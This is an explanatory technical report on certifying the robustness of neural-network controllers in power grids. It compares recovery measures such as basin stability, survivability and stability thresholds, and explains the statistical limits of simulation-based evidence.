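# Robustness certification of learned controllers in power grids and critical infrastructure

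## What is a learned grid controller, and what would it mean to certify one?

A power grid connects generators to consumers through a network of lines, and it has to balance supply and demand from second to second. Automatic controllers do most of this work. They adjust the output of power stations, keep voltages within limits and disconnect equipment in an emergency, and nearly all of them follow rules that an engineer wrote and can check. A learned controller, or neural policy, is a neural network trained on data or in simulation to map grid measurements to control actions. Researchers have trained such networks to control frequency and voltage and to switch lines. Certifying one means establishing, before it acts on a real grid, how the grid will behave under its control, especially after a large disturbance such as a short circuit or the loss of a power station.

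### Generators, faults and inverters

Grids carry alternating current, which repeatedly reverses direction, completing 50 cycles a second (50 hertz) in Europe and 60 in the United States. Large rotating generators have traditionally set this frequency. In *Inertia and the Power Grid*, Denholm, Mai and colleagues (2020) picture the generators of one grid as linked by electromagnetic chains that keep them turning in step.

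A generator's voltage wave runs slightly ahead of the waves elsewhere in the grid, and the power it sends out grows with the sine of that lead angle. Up to 90 degrees, a machine that speeds up gains angle, delivers more power and so slows down again. Beyond 90 degrees, a larger angle means less power delivered, and a machine that goes far enough falls out of step with the rest (loses synchronism) and has to be disconnected before it does damage.

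A fault is usually what pushes a machine that far. For example, a short circuit may strike the line that connects a generator to the grid. Relays open the line to clear the fault, and for a moment the generator cannot deliver its power. Steam or water keeps driving the turbine, so the machine accelerates. When the line closes again a fraction of a second later, the machine is at a different angle and speed, and it may or may not regain synchronism with the grid.

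Losing a power station instead lowers the frequency of the whole grid, because demand now exceeds supply and the remaining machines supply the difference from their rotational energy. This stored energy, called inertia, lasts a few seconds, about as long as mechanical governors take to open the valves of other power stations. Relays automatically cut off some customers if the frequency falls below 59.5 hertz in most of the United States, or 59.3 in Texas. Both thresholds are only about one per cent below the normal 60 hertz.

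Solar panels, modern wind turbines and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, which are power electronics and do not inherently supply inertia. Most inverters are grid-following, which means they track the voltage wave that rotating machines produce and inject current in time with it. A grid-forming inverter produces its own wave. In both types, software governs the response, which can be very fast. According to Denholm and colleagues, most conventional power stations can change their output by less than 2 per cent of capacity per second, wind can change by up to 25 per cent per second, and solar can cover its full range in less than a second. An IEEE task force that began work in 2016 concluded that the existing terms no longer covered such a grid. Its paper, *Definition and classification of power system stability* (2020), extends the classic definitions to include the effects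 of fast power electronics.

### What there is to control

Frequency control acts within seconds, and all generators share the result. Under the conventional rule, called droop, a generator or inverter changes its power in proportion to the deviation in frequency. Rotating machines are largely limited to this linear response. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (Cui, Jiang and Zhang, 2022) starts from the observation that an inverter can produce almost any response curve within its power limits, and that a straight line is not the best one for the usual measures of cost.

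Voltage is more local. Operators control it mainly with reactive power, which flows back and forth between source and load without delivering net energy. The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal shows how quickly voltage control can fail. Three groups of Spanish generators totalling about 2,000 megawatts disconnected within 20 seconds as voltage rose, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators. Four seconds after the third group disconnected, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco were disconnected too. Many renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. Spain also had shunt reactors, coils that lower voltage, but staff switched them by hand. About 58 per cent of their capacity was connected at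 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.

The blackout shows that some of these tasks are too fast for people to do, but that is not a case for neural networks. In its accompanying statement, ENTSO-E (2026) describes the recommended remedies as already deployable, and the report's list of them starts with ordinary automatic voltage control.

When normal control has failed, emergency action means shedding load, disconnecting generators and afterwards restoring supply. In the Iberian case, automatic load shedding operated but could not stop a collapse driven by excess voltage. Line switching, or topology control, is slower. An operator can open and close breakers to steer power away from an overloaded line at almost no cost, but the number of possible combinations grows rapidly with the size of the grid, and simulating each one takes time. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning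 with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) identifies both obstacles and addresses them with a network that predicts which actions risk an overload, so that only a short list of candidates needs attention. More specialised methods still do better on larger grids.

*Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid* (Jin, 2025) lists further candidates for learned control, including electric vehicle charging and the economic dispatch of power stations, where mistakes mostly cost money. Certification matters most for fast tasks, where a wrong action can turn a disturbance into a blackout before anyone can intervene.

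### How a neural policy is trained, and why engineers want one

In reinforcement learning the network acts on a simulated grid and receives a score, the reward, after each step. Write s for the state of the grid at time t and a for the action taken. Training adjusts the weights of the network to make the expected total

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

as large as possible, where r is the reward and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. For frequency control the reward typically penalises the deviation in frequency and the effort spent on correcting it.

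Lee, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Optimizes Power Dispatch in Decentralized Power Grid*, give a fair idea of how much a learned controller can help. They reduced a model of the British grid to 54 nodes, cut one generator's output by 30 per cent, and let a neural policy decide how much extra power each other node should supply. They measured the variance of frequency across the grid, averaged over all such failures. It was 0.171 with no response, 0.037 under the best of five fixed rules, and 0.011 under the learned policy after about a million training episodes.

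Imitation learning does not need a reward. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a network is trained to reproduce the actions an expert took in many recorded states, much as it would be trained to label pictures. The expert is often a slow program. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of line switching, reports that eight of 22 solutions use imitation. In *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024) trained a network to copy two rule-based experts, one of which accounts for the possible loss of a further line. The network alone did slightly worse than the experts. With a few extra simulations to check its proposals, it matched them using far less computation. Imitation learning has also been applied to frequency control. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for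 Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) builds a stability requirement into the training.

Learned controllers are attractive because they are fast, allow a freer choice of response, and in some designs don't need an exact model of the grid. In *Model-Free Power System Stability Enhancement with Dissipativity-Based Neural Control*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use recorded states and inputs directly to train controllers for inverters that mimic generators, partly because an accurate model is often unavailable.

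Training covers only a finite number of the infinitely many situations the grid can be in. Designers usually discourage instability by adding a large penalty to the reward, an approach Cui and colleagues call ad hoc. They warn that a controller whose behaviour looks reasonable in training may destabilise the grid in testing.

### One generator on one line

A very small model is enough to show what is at stake. Take one generator connected by one line to a grid so large that nothing the generator does can disturb it. Let d be the angle by which the generator leads the grid and w its speed deviation, which is zero when the two are in step. Then

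$$d' = w, \qquad w' = P - 0.1\,w - K \sin d - u(w)$$

where the prime means rate of change. P is the power that the turbine feeds in, 0.1w is damping, and K sin d is the power that leaves through the line, so that K is the most the line can carry. The last term, u(w), is the controller: extra power drawn off in response to the speed deviation, for instance by a battery that starts charging. Here P = 1 and K = 2. Researchers use this model widely as a first test. Bien, Schultz and colleagues (2021), in *Resilience basins of complex systems*, take it with K = 8, and Wang and colleagues begin their experiments with a single inverter on a large grid, which obeys an equation of the same kind.

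The pair (d, w) fully describes the machine's state at a given moment. The set of all possible pairs is the state space, here a plane, and the machine traces a path through it over time.

With no controller (u = 0), the machine can rest wherever w = 0 and 2 sin d = 1, so d is either 30 or 150 degrees. The operating state is at 30 degrees, and the machine swings back to it after a small push. The state at 150 degrees is unstable, so even the slightest push sends the machine away from it.

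A third possibility is that the machine turns so fast against the grid that the pull of the line alternates between braking and driving and nearly cancels over each turn. Then only damping holds the machine back, and since 0.1w balances P when w is 10, the machine settles into a runaway at a speed deviation of about 10. The operating state and the runaway are both attractors, meaning that the system settles into each from a whole set of starting points. The set of starting points that lead to the operating state is its region of attraction.

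*Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems* (Hellmann, Schultz and colleagues, 2016) scales the same kind of equation so that one unit of time is 0.18 seconds and a speed deviation of 0.25 is roughly 0.2 hertz. On that scale, the runaway lies about 8 hertz above the normal frequency. No real generator would get there, and *Timing of Transients* (2016) notes that generators would usually switch off first. The runaway attractor is best taken as representing the loss of the machine.

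In the fault described earlier, the line opens and then closes again. While it is open, it carries no power and the machine accelerates. After one unit of time, the machine has reached 58 degrees with a speed deviation of 0.95. If the line closes then, the machine oscillates and settles at 30 degrees. If the line stays open for two units, which is only a fifth of a second longer, the machine reaches 137 degrees with a deviation of 1.8. It then passes 150 degrees even though the line has closed, and its angle keeps growing.

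The standard test of stability against small disturbances does not distinguish between them. It replaces the sine curve with its tangent at 30 degrees, and in this approximation small swings die out as e^(−0.05t). The decay rate is half the damping constant and does not depend on K. Raising K from 2 to 8 therefore leaves the rate unchanged, but the largest sudden jump in speed that the machine can absorb from rest rises from about 1.8 to about 5.3.

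A learned controller makes this worse. Suppose one controller is plain droop, u = 0.1w, which doubles the damping and halves the runaway speed to 5. The other is a network that reproduces this line for deviations up to 1, because its training data went no further, and outputs zero above that. The two are identical near the operating state, so every small-disturbance test will give the same result for both. But the network leaves the runaway speed near 10 and gives a different region of attraction. The closed loop, meaning the machine and its controller together, therefore needs to be examined far from its intended operating state.

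### The four parts of a certificate

In this report, a certificate consists of a claim about the closed loop, the set of disturbances the claim covers, the grid model it assumes, and the evidence for it, which is either a proof or a statistical confidence. Bien and colleagues use a similar checklist for resilience, which covers what the system is, what it has to sustain, against which influences, and how it responds. A certificate adds the requirement for evidence.

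The result for the British grid concerns average variance in frequency under single failures of one size, simulated on a 54-node reduced model. It is a respectable measurement of performance, but it doesn't establish whether the grid returns to its operating state after a larger failure, which Lee and colleagues did not set out to show.

Claims about recovery come in several strengths, and people mix them up easily.

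The p in "recovers with probability p", which physicists call basin stability, depends on how likely we assume each disturbance to be. If p is 0.99, one disturbance in a hundred still ends in the runaway, and we may not know which.

The claim that a grid "recovers from every state in this set" allows no exceptions and usually rests on a proof. The proof may use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every path in the region. But the set may be much smaller than the true region of attraction, and the claim does not cover any fault that carries the grid outside the set.

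"Never leaves its limits" applies to the machine's whole trajectory, so a machine can violate it and still recover. The machine in the example recovered from the shorter outage, but its speed deviation reached 0.95 on the way, almost four times the 0.25 that corresponds to a typical limit in a large grid. Hellmann and colleagues point out that once a real grid crosses such a threshold, protective devices and further controls intervene, and the equations that predicted recovery no longer describe the grid. A machine can also stay within its limits without ever coming to rest, if it keeps swinging inside them.

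In the reinforcement learning literature, "safe" can mean something weaker than any of these. One common formulation in Jin's survey requires only that the expected total cost of violations stay below a threshold. This suits cases where an occasional breach does no harm, such as battery wear, but not loss of synchronism, where even one occurrence can do harm.

All three kinds of claim are easy to state for one machine with two variables and a known equation. A real grid has thousands of variables, limiters that activate abruptly, and a model with errors nobody has found yet. The question is whether measures of how a grid returns to its operating state after a large disturbance can fill in the four parts for a neural policy on such a grid, well enough for an operator to rely on the result.

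## How is recovery from a large disturbance measured?

A droop controller and a neural network that copies it only at low speeds behave identically near the operating state but have different regions of attraction. Researchers can draw this region for a machine with two variables but not for a grid with thousands, so they reduce it to a few numbers. The best known is basin stability, and most of the others measure something it leaves out.

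### Basin stability

The measure comes from Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*. They picture a marble resting in a valley on a hilly track, immersed in honey so that it creeps and never overshoots. The standard test for small disturbances measures the curvature of the valley floor, which determines how fast the marble creeps back after a nudge. Whether it comes back after a hard shove depends on where the nearest hilltops are, not on the curvature of the valley floor.

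Basin stability is the probability that the system returns. Let x be the state just after a disturbance, ρ(x) the probability density of such states, and χ(x) a function that is 1 if the system returns from x to its operating state and 0 if it does not. Then

$$S_B = \int \chi(x)\,\rho(x)\,dx.$$

If all states in a chosen box are equally likely, basin stability is the fraction of the box that lies inside the region of attraction. To estimate it, one draws states at random from the box, simulates each, and computes the fraction that return to the operating point. Menck and colleagues used 500 draws per estimate, which keeps the standard error below 0.023.

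Their first example is a forest. Trees recycle rainfall, so a dry region can support a forest only if enough of it is already standing. With C the share of land under trees, the model is

$$C' = \begin{cases} r(1-C)\,C - xC & \text{if } C > C_{\text{crit}} \\ -xC & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where r is the growth rate, x the death rate, and C_crit the cover below which nothing regrows. The forest settles at C = 1 − x/r, and after a small loss it recovers at the rate r − x. Neither expression contains C_crit, which rises as the climate dries. Suppose r is five times x. The forest then covers 80 per cent of the land. With C_crit at 20 per cent, it can lose 60 percentage points and grow back. With C_crit at 70 per cent, a loss of just over 10 points kills it. The recovery rate is 4x in both cases, so small disturbances give no warning at all.

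In the second example, which concerns networks, the two approaches give opposite rankings. Menck and colleagues took rings of 100 identical oscillators, each with eight neighbours on average, and rewired a growing share of the links at random. Linear theory ranks such networks by the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of a matrix that describes the links. By that ranking, random networks are the best at keeping their oscillators in step. Basin stability fell exponentially as the networks became more random, so it ranked the regular ones first. Menck and colleagues conjecture that real grids and neural networks, which are neither regular nor random, are a compromise between the two kinds of stability. The oscillators were a textbook chaotic system, not generators, so the result is evidence that the two rankings can be opposed but is of little use in deciding how to wire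 a grid.

The analyst has to choose the distribution of disturbances, ρ, and this choice can strongly affect the basin stability. In the running example, a single generator (P = 1, K = 2, no controller) is disturbed by a sudden change of speed from rest. In simulation, it recovers from any jump between about −2.0 and 1.8. A positive jump above 1.8 carries it past 150 degrees. If it is slowed by more than 2.0, it first swings backwards, and then the turbine and the line drive it forward again, fast enough to pass 150 degrees on the return. If all jumps between −4 and 4 are equally likely, the basin stability is 0.48. For a range of −2 to 2 it is 0.95, and for −1.5 to 1.5 it is 1. Only ρ differs between these three cases, so a basin stability can't be interpreted without it.

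### One node at a time

In a grid with many machines, researchers usually disturb one node at a time, either a generator or a consumer. The disturbed node starts with a random angle and speed, while every other node starts in the operating state. This gives a separate probability of recovery for each disturbed node, called single-node basin stability. *On structural and dynamical factors determining the integrated basin instability* (2019) contrasts it with the multiple-node version, which disturbs several nodes at once.

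Even when only one node is disturbed, the whole grid has to recover, and the node that fails may be a different one. *Network susceptibilities* (2016) gives an example on the layout of the British transmission grid. When the power fed in next to a dead end (a node with only one line) rises briefly, the dead end's neighbour recovers, but the dead end permanently loses synchronism. This explains why nodes next to dead ends have particularly low basin stability in extensive simulations. *Power grid stability under perturbation of single nodes* (2018) finds the same pattern in one of its two grid models, where nodes 51 and 64, the neighbours of dead-end nodes 14 and 25, have the highest failure probabilities.

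Single-node values are useful for finding weak spots, but they support only a narrow claim about safety, because none of the distributions used to compute them includes a storm that strikes two regions at once.

### Limits and speed of return

Basin stability depends only on where a trajectory ends, so a machine that breaks its limits and then settles counts as a success.

Survivability, which Hellmann and colleagues introduced, closes this gap. The analyst names a set of allowed states and a time t. Survivability S(t) is the probability that the system stays inside the allowed set from the disturbance until t. It splits into two factors:

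$$S(t) = \mu(X^{+}) \cdot S^{+}(t)$$

Here μ(X⁺) is the probability that the disturbance leaves the system within its limits, and S⁺(t) is the probability that the system then stays within them. S⁺(t) is the informative factor, because μ(X⁺) depends only on the disturbances and the limits.

Hellmann and colleagues compared survivability with basin stability on a model of the Scandinavian grid with 236 nodes and 320 lines. For each node, they drew 300 random disturbances and simulated 18 seconds of real time, counting a run as a survival if no node's speed deviation reached 5. This threshold, which they call an illustrative extreme, is 20 times the typical limit in a large grid. They found no significant correlation between the two measures across the nodes, and concluded that where a trajectory ends is a poor predictor of how it behaves along the way. They are probably right, but some of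 the disagreement may arise because the basin stability values came from disturbances with speeds up to 100, while the survivability values came from speeds up to 5.

They also found that the first swing mostly decides the outcome, so simulating one second is typically enough. At a few nodes, a disturbance is very likely to grow for a while before it dies out. This can happen in a network because energy that leaves one node can speed up another. It cannot happen in the single generator without a controller after a small jump in speed, since damping only removes energy and the speed never exceeds its starting value.

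van Kan, Jegminat and colleagues (2016), in *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems*, keep the requirement to return and add a second one. Their measure is

$$S_C = \int \chi_C(x)\,\chi(x)\,\rho(x)\,dx$$

where χ_C(x) is 1 if the path from x satisfies a constraint of the analyst's choosing. The constraint can be a limit on the state, a limit on how fast the state changes, or a condition on the whole path, such as a maximum return time. By construction the result is never larger than basin stability.

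The return-time version matters most when basin stability is already 1 and so can't distinguish fast recovery from slow. van Kan and colleagues show this with a model of the global carbon cycle. For some settings, every disturbance eventually dies out, so basin stability is 1, yet some paths linger near a state with almost no vegetation. The same problem can arise with the generator. A strong droop controller, u = w, removes the runaway, so the machine returns from practically every starting point. Any controller that does this has a basin stability of 1, however long recovery takes.

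van Kan and colleagues did not study grids. The nearest grid result is from Bien and colleagues, who took a single generator on a line of capacity K = 8 and limited the accumulated cost of a disturbance. They defined a performance index that equals 1 in the operating state and falls as the angle and speed depart from it, added up the shortfall over time, and counted a recovery only if the total stayed below 12. This is essentially a limit on recovery time. From 40,000 samples they estimated that the states that pass fill 47.3 units of a sampling region of 125.7, or 38 per cent. The limit of 12 is arbitrary, and a different one would give a different percentage.

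### The smallest fatal disturbance

All the measures so far are averages, so they can be high while one particular small disturbance is fatal. Klinshov, Nekorkin and Kurths (2015), in *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems*, propose measuring the distance from the operating state to the nearest point on the edge of the region of attraction:

$$\sigma = \inf\{\operatorname{dist}(a,b) : a \in A,\; b \in \partial B\}$$

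where A is the operating state and ∂B the edge of its region of attraction. They call σ the stability threshold. No disturbance smaller than σ can be fatal, and the line from a to b gives the most dangerous direction. To find it, their algorithm moves away from the operating state until the system no longer returns, locates the edge by bisection, and then slides along the edge towards the operating state until it can get no closer.

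One test used a pendulum that obeys the same equation as the generator, with the line capacity set to 1. The nearest edge of the basin of attraction lies on the side of positive speeds when the driving power P is below about 0.15, and on the side of negative speeds when P is higher. Basin stability was higher for negative disturbances at every value of P. Above 0.15, it would therefore lead an engineer to guard against positive disturbances, even though the smallest disturbance that prevents recovery is negative.

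The gap between average and worst case widens with the number of variables. Klinshov and colleagues consider disturbances of fixed size q and random direction in a system with N variables. When q is slightly above σ, the probability of failure grows only as

$$1 - S_B \sim (q-\sigma)^{(N-1)/2}.$$

With N = 101 the exponent is 50, so a random disturbance just above the threshold will almost never point in the dangerous direction. Someone who knows that direction can aim a disturbance along it every time.

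Two battery controllers for the generator give a small example of the same thing. Controller A only charges the battery, drawing power u = 0.2w when the machine runs fast and zero otherwise. Controller B only discharges it, with u = 0.8w when the machine runs slow and zero otherwise (a negative u feeds power in). In simulation, A recovers from speed jumps between about −2.6 and 2.1, and B from jumps between about −2.9 and 1.8. Both ranges are 4.7 wide, so if all jumps between −4 and 4 are equally likely, both controllers have a basin stability of 0.59.

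The smallest jump from which the machine fails to recover is 2.1 under A and 1.8 under B, and it is also 1.8 with no controller. After a forward jump, the machine runs fast until it reaches 150 degrees, and B does nothing over that stretch. B makes up for this in the average because the machine recovers from large backward jumps under B but not under A. Basin stability therefore gives no reason to prefer either controller, even though faults on the line push the machine forward, the direction in which A tolerates larger jumps.

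Finding a worst case also requires choosing how to measure a disturbance's size. Without a controller, the smallest fatal speed jump is 1.8 forwards, and the smallest fatal shift in angle is 79 degrees backwards. Which of these is smaller depends on how many degrees we count as equal to one unit of speed. Halekotte and Feudel (2020), in *Minimal fatal shocks in multistable complex networks*, treat this choice as a matter of interpretation as much as technique. For grids, they avoid it by disturbing only the speeds.

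The search used a model of the British grid with 120 nodes and 165 lines, in which half the nodes were randomly assigned as generators and half as consumers. It starts from random fatal disturbances, then repeatedly shrinks the best one while adjusting its direction to keep it fatal. In the case described in detail, the smallest fatal disturbance overloads the only line connecting the seven northernmost nodes to the rest of the grid. Five of those seven are consumers, so the line runs close to capacity even before the disturbance. The disturbance slows the northern nodes and speeds up others far away, in a smooth gradient. The speeds soon return nearly to normal, but the line has exceeded its capacity, and the grid then loses synchrony. Random sampling would hardly ever produce this pattern across 120 nodes.

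Neither search is guaranteed to find the smallest fatal disturbance. If a search finds a fatal disturbance of size 2, the threshold is at most 2 and may be lower. A certificate needs a lower bound, a size below which no disturbance is fatal.

Alvares and Banerjee (2024), in *How Network Topology Affects the Strength of Dangerous Power Grid Perturbations*, define two measures that fall between the average and the worst case. The basin stability bound is the smallest strength d at which fewer than 95 per cent of disturbances up to strength d lead to recovery. The survivability bound is defined the same way, but for survival instead of recovery. Strength is the energy needed to push one node's angle out of place, and the analyst sets the 95 per cent tolerance. In 50 synthetic grids of 100 nodes each, certain tree-like structures and the number of lines at a node strongly predicted low bounds.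 Unlike basin stability, these bounds give engineers a disturbance strength to work with, but up to 5 per cent of disturbances below that strength can still lead to failure.

### Real faults

On a grid, a short circuit occurs, a relay clears it, and the two together determine the state from which the grid must recover. Modeling this as a sudden displacement of one node's angle and speed is a mathematical convenience.

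Engineers have long used the critical clearing time, the longest a fault can last if the system is to recover after the fault is removed. The analyst chooses the fault, its location, and the load on the grid beforehand. For the generator, if the fault opens the line completely, the critical clearing time with no controller is about 1.4 units, or 0.25 seconds. Controller B leaves it unchanged because the machine runs fast throughout the fault, while Controller A raises it to about 1.6 units, or 0.29 seconds. The critical clearing time therefore distinguishes the two controllers, which basin stability could not, and engineers can compare it directly with the speed of the relays. But each value covers only one fault from one starting condition, and a machine can pass the test even if it breaks every frequency limit before it recovers.

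In *Probabilistic Stability Assessment for Active Distribution Grids*, Liemann, Strenge and colleagues (2021) measured survivability by simulating short circuits in a 12-bus benchmark grid (a bus is a point where lines, loads and generators meet). Each fault had a random duration, around 150 milliseconds, and a random electrical resistance. A run counted as a survival if the voltage at every bus stayed above the ride-through curve in the German connection rules, which sets how low the voltage may be at each moment after a fault before a plant may disconnect. With 1,000 short circuits simulated at each bus, the survival rate was lowest for faults at bus 3, at 0.881 ± 0.016.

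A short circuit at bus 3 does more harm than one would expect, given that the bus is fairly central rather than at the end of a line. Liemann and colleagues suspect that the cause is the high impedance of the line that feeds it. During a fault there, loads further along draw more current to keep their power constant, and all of that current must come through that line. The effect disappears when the simulated loads behave differently, which is one example of how the model's details change the value.

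In *Predicting the Fault-Ride-Through Probability of Inverter-Dominated Power Grids Using Machine Learning*, Nauck, Büttner and colleagues (2026) apply a similar measure to grids that run entirely on renewable sources, with half of those sources connected through grid-forming inverters. Their fault-ride-through probability is the fraction of states just after a fault from which every bus stays within its voltage ride-through curves and within 2 hertz of normal frequency. They built 1,000 synthetic grids of 70 to 80 buses and tested 1,000 states at each bus. The mean probability was 0.522 on these grids and 0.589 on IEEE-96, a standard test grid. Buses with identical equipment ranged from always riding through to never doing so, depending on their place in the network.

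Nauck and colleagues drew the states after a fault from a wide range, with the voltage at the bus anywhere from zero to normal and any phase angle, because simulating the faults themselves would have taken too much computation. The values are good for ranking buses, but they are not estimates of how often a real grid would fail, so a mean of 0.522 does not imply that half of all faults would bring the grid down.

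In some observed cases, a smaller power imbalance led to failure where a larger one did not. This undermines the common testing practice of simulating only the few most severe faults and assuming that milder ones are safe.

### Disturbances that leave the state alone

Some threats do not displace the state at all. A slow change in who produces power is one, and for a learned controller so is a failed sensor or a delayed measurement. Bien and colleagues extend the idea of a basin to such cases. They describe the disturbance by any parameters that suit it and define the resilience basin as the set of parameter values with which the system can cope. The resilience is then

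$$R = \int \alpha(e)\,\rho(e)\,de$$

where e stands for the disturbance parameters, ρ(e) for their probability density, and α(e) for the probability that the system's performance meets the analyst's conditions. When e is a displacement of the state and the condition is return, R is basin stability again.

Bien and colleagues' main example is a grid of 100 nodes where households install solar panels in an unplanned way. The disturbance is described by the number of households that install panels, from 1 to 99, and the ratio of each one's production to its consumption, from 0.1 to 10. The grid passes if its average shortfall over 60 days is no worse than one node going unserved for one day a year. With enough spending on stronger lines, R reaches 1. With household batteries, R levels off at about 0.7 no matter how many are bought, because batteries smooth out fluctuations but cannot carry away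 a lasting surplus. They warn that their model is too simple to support conclusions about real grids.

To calculate R, the analyst chooses a distribution of states, as for basin stability, but also the parameters, the measure of performance and the pass mark. Each of these choices can raise or lower R, so two published values are comparable only if all of them match.

| Measure | Average or worst case | Depends on operating limits? | Depends on time? |
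|---|---|---|---|
| Basin stability | Average over the chosen disturbances | No | No |
| Survivability | Average | Yes | Yes, through the time the system must last; the speed of return does not count |
| Constrained basin stability | Average | If the constraint sets limits | If the constraint sets a return time |
| Stability threshold, smallest fatal disturbance | Worst case | No | No |
| Basin stability bound | In between: the size at which failures exceed a set share | No | No |
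| Survivability bound | In between, as above | Yes | Yes, as for survivability |
| Critical clearing time | Longest tolerable duration of one stated fault | Only if breaking a limit counts as failure | Length of the fault, not of the recovery |
| Fault-ride-through probability | Average over faults or the states they leave | Yes | Yes, where the limits change with time after the fault |
| Resilience (size of the resilience basin) | Average | If the pass mark includes them | If the pass mark includes it |

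## What does a recovery rate estimated from simulations prove?

Nobody can calculate basin stability exactly for a large grid, so published values are estimates. Each is the fraction of N independently drawn disturbances from which the simulated system recovered. In *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016) attribute the error to the limited number of runs and to inaccuracies in the simulations.

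### The size of the error

Each run works like the toss of a weighted coin. It scores 1 with probability p, the true basin stability, and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). The variances of independent runs add up, and dividing the total score by N divides its variance by N². The standard error of the estimate is therefore

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so the standard error is at most 0.5/√N, which is 0.022 for 500 runs and 0.005 for 10,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

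The number of state variables does not appear in this formula. Each simulation ends in a single yes or no, whether it has two variables or two thousand, and the scatter of N such results depends only on p. Mapping the region of attraction, by contrast, takes a number of runs that grows exponentially with the number of variables. With ten values per variable, the single generator needs 100 runs, while a power grid of 120 such machines has 240 variables and needs 10^240. Sampling avoids this growth because it measures only how much of the distribution lies in the region, not the region's shape.

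For the generator without a controller, with speed jumps between −4 and 4, the true recovery rate p is 0.48. An estimate from 500 simulations will fall between about 0.43 and 0.52 in 95 per cent of cases. That is good enough for ranking the nodes of a grid. It is less useful for safety, which depends on the failure rate q = 1 − p, a small number in a safe system. The relative error of q over N runs is about 1/√(qN), so measuring rare failures takes many runs. Five failures in 500 runs are compatible with any failure rate from about 0.3 to 2.3 per cent. Measuring a rate of 0.0001 to within a tenth of its value takes about a million runs.

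### When no run fails

A good controller may get through the whole test without a failure. The estimated standard error is then zero, which obviously does not mean that the controller never fails. A better approach is to ask how large q could be if N clean runs are still to be reasonably likely. The probability of N clean runs is (1 − q)^N. Setting it to 5 per cent gives

$$(1-q)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

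A controller that fails more often than this would pass the test less than one time in twenty. The same expression gives the chance that a test misses a known danger. Suppose that the fatal disturbances have a total probability of 0.0001:

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Chance of missing a failure region of probability 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 95% |
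| 10,000 | 0.03% | 37% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | practically zero |

The bound needs to be smaller if the controller will face disturbances more often. If it faces 1,000 a year, a failure rate of 0.03 per cent allows about one failure every three years.

Researchers have often tested neural controllers with far fewer runs than this. *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability* (2022) reports simulations from 100 random states at the edge of the region covered by the training data. If every simulation ends close to the target, it calls the system "likely to be semi-globally stable". But 100 successful runs show only that the controller fails from less than about 3 per cent of the states at that edge.

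Nauck, Lindner and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Dynamic Stability Assessment of Power Grid Topologies using Graph Neural Networks*, are stricter. They look for "troublemakers", nodes where a speed disturbance of at most 2.5 can grow to more than 15 (about 2.4 hertz) somewhere in the grid. They count a node as a troublemaker until simulations show otherwise at 99.9 per cent confidence. At that confidence level, 1,000 runs that all stay within the limit prove only that at least 99.31 per cent of disturbances do so. If they had required 99.9 per cent of disturbances to stay within the limit, every node would have counted as a troublemaker, even those that never exceeded it in simulation. They suggest 99 per cent as a more reasonable requirement for 1,000 runs.

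### What a clean test leaves open

The bound applies only to the distribution the analyst chose. The network that copies droop control only up to a speed deviation of 1 will recover from every one of 10,000 random jumps between −1 and 1. The claim that it fails after fewer than 0.03 per cent of such jumps is then correct, but an operator learns almost nothing from it, because the generator would recover from the same jumps with no controller.

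Nauck, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Stability Landscapes in Synchronization Networks*, offer a partial remedy. They divide the plane of angle and speed disturbances at each node into 20 by 20 cells and keep a separate recovery rate for each cell. The overall rate is

$$S_B = \sum_c w_c\, S_c$$

where S_c is the recovery rate in cell c and w_c is the probability that a disturbance falls there. Operators who disagree with the original distribution can put in their own weights without running anything again. The 10,000 runs per node leave only about 25 per cell, though, so a single cell's rate can have a standard error of 0.1.

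An average can also hide a danger close to the operating state. The same study draws the angle from the full circle and the speed from −15 to 15. Of 10,000 such draws, only about nine land within 10 degrees and 0.25 units of speed of the operating state, although a working grid spends nearly all its time near there. Larger disturbances also pass through this neighbourhood as the grid recovers, which tests it a little more, but in a grid with many variables they may all arrive by a few similar routes. A narrow region of states from which the grid cannot recover could therefore extend almost to the operating state and hardly change the rate.

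There is some evidence that neural controllers have this problem. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, studied simple reinforcement learning benchmarks. They found that a typical controller with a high average score still had many persistent low-scoring solutions, which an adversary could easily exploit. *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification* (2025) measures the boundaries between regions of behaviour and the strength of unwanted attractors, and reports critical flaws in policies that look successful by reward alone. Neither paper concerns power grids, and reward is not the same as recovery, but average reward and recovery rate are both averages and can hide the same kinds of failure.

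The bound also assumes that the analyst settled on the controller before seeing the test results. Developers usually train many. Suppose they train 100, run all of them on the same 10,000 disturbances and keep one that never failed. The chance that some controller with a failure rate above q gets through is at most 100 times the chance for a single one, so the calculation becomes

$$100\,(1-q)^{10{,}000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{\ln 2000}{10{,}000} \approx 0.08\%.$$

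The bound has risen from 0.03 to about 0.08 per cent because testing more controllers makes it more likely that one passes by luck. If all 100 controllers failed at a rate of 0.05 per cent, each in unrelated places, any given controller would have only a 0.7 per cent chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passed would be about 50 per cent.

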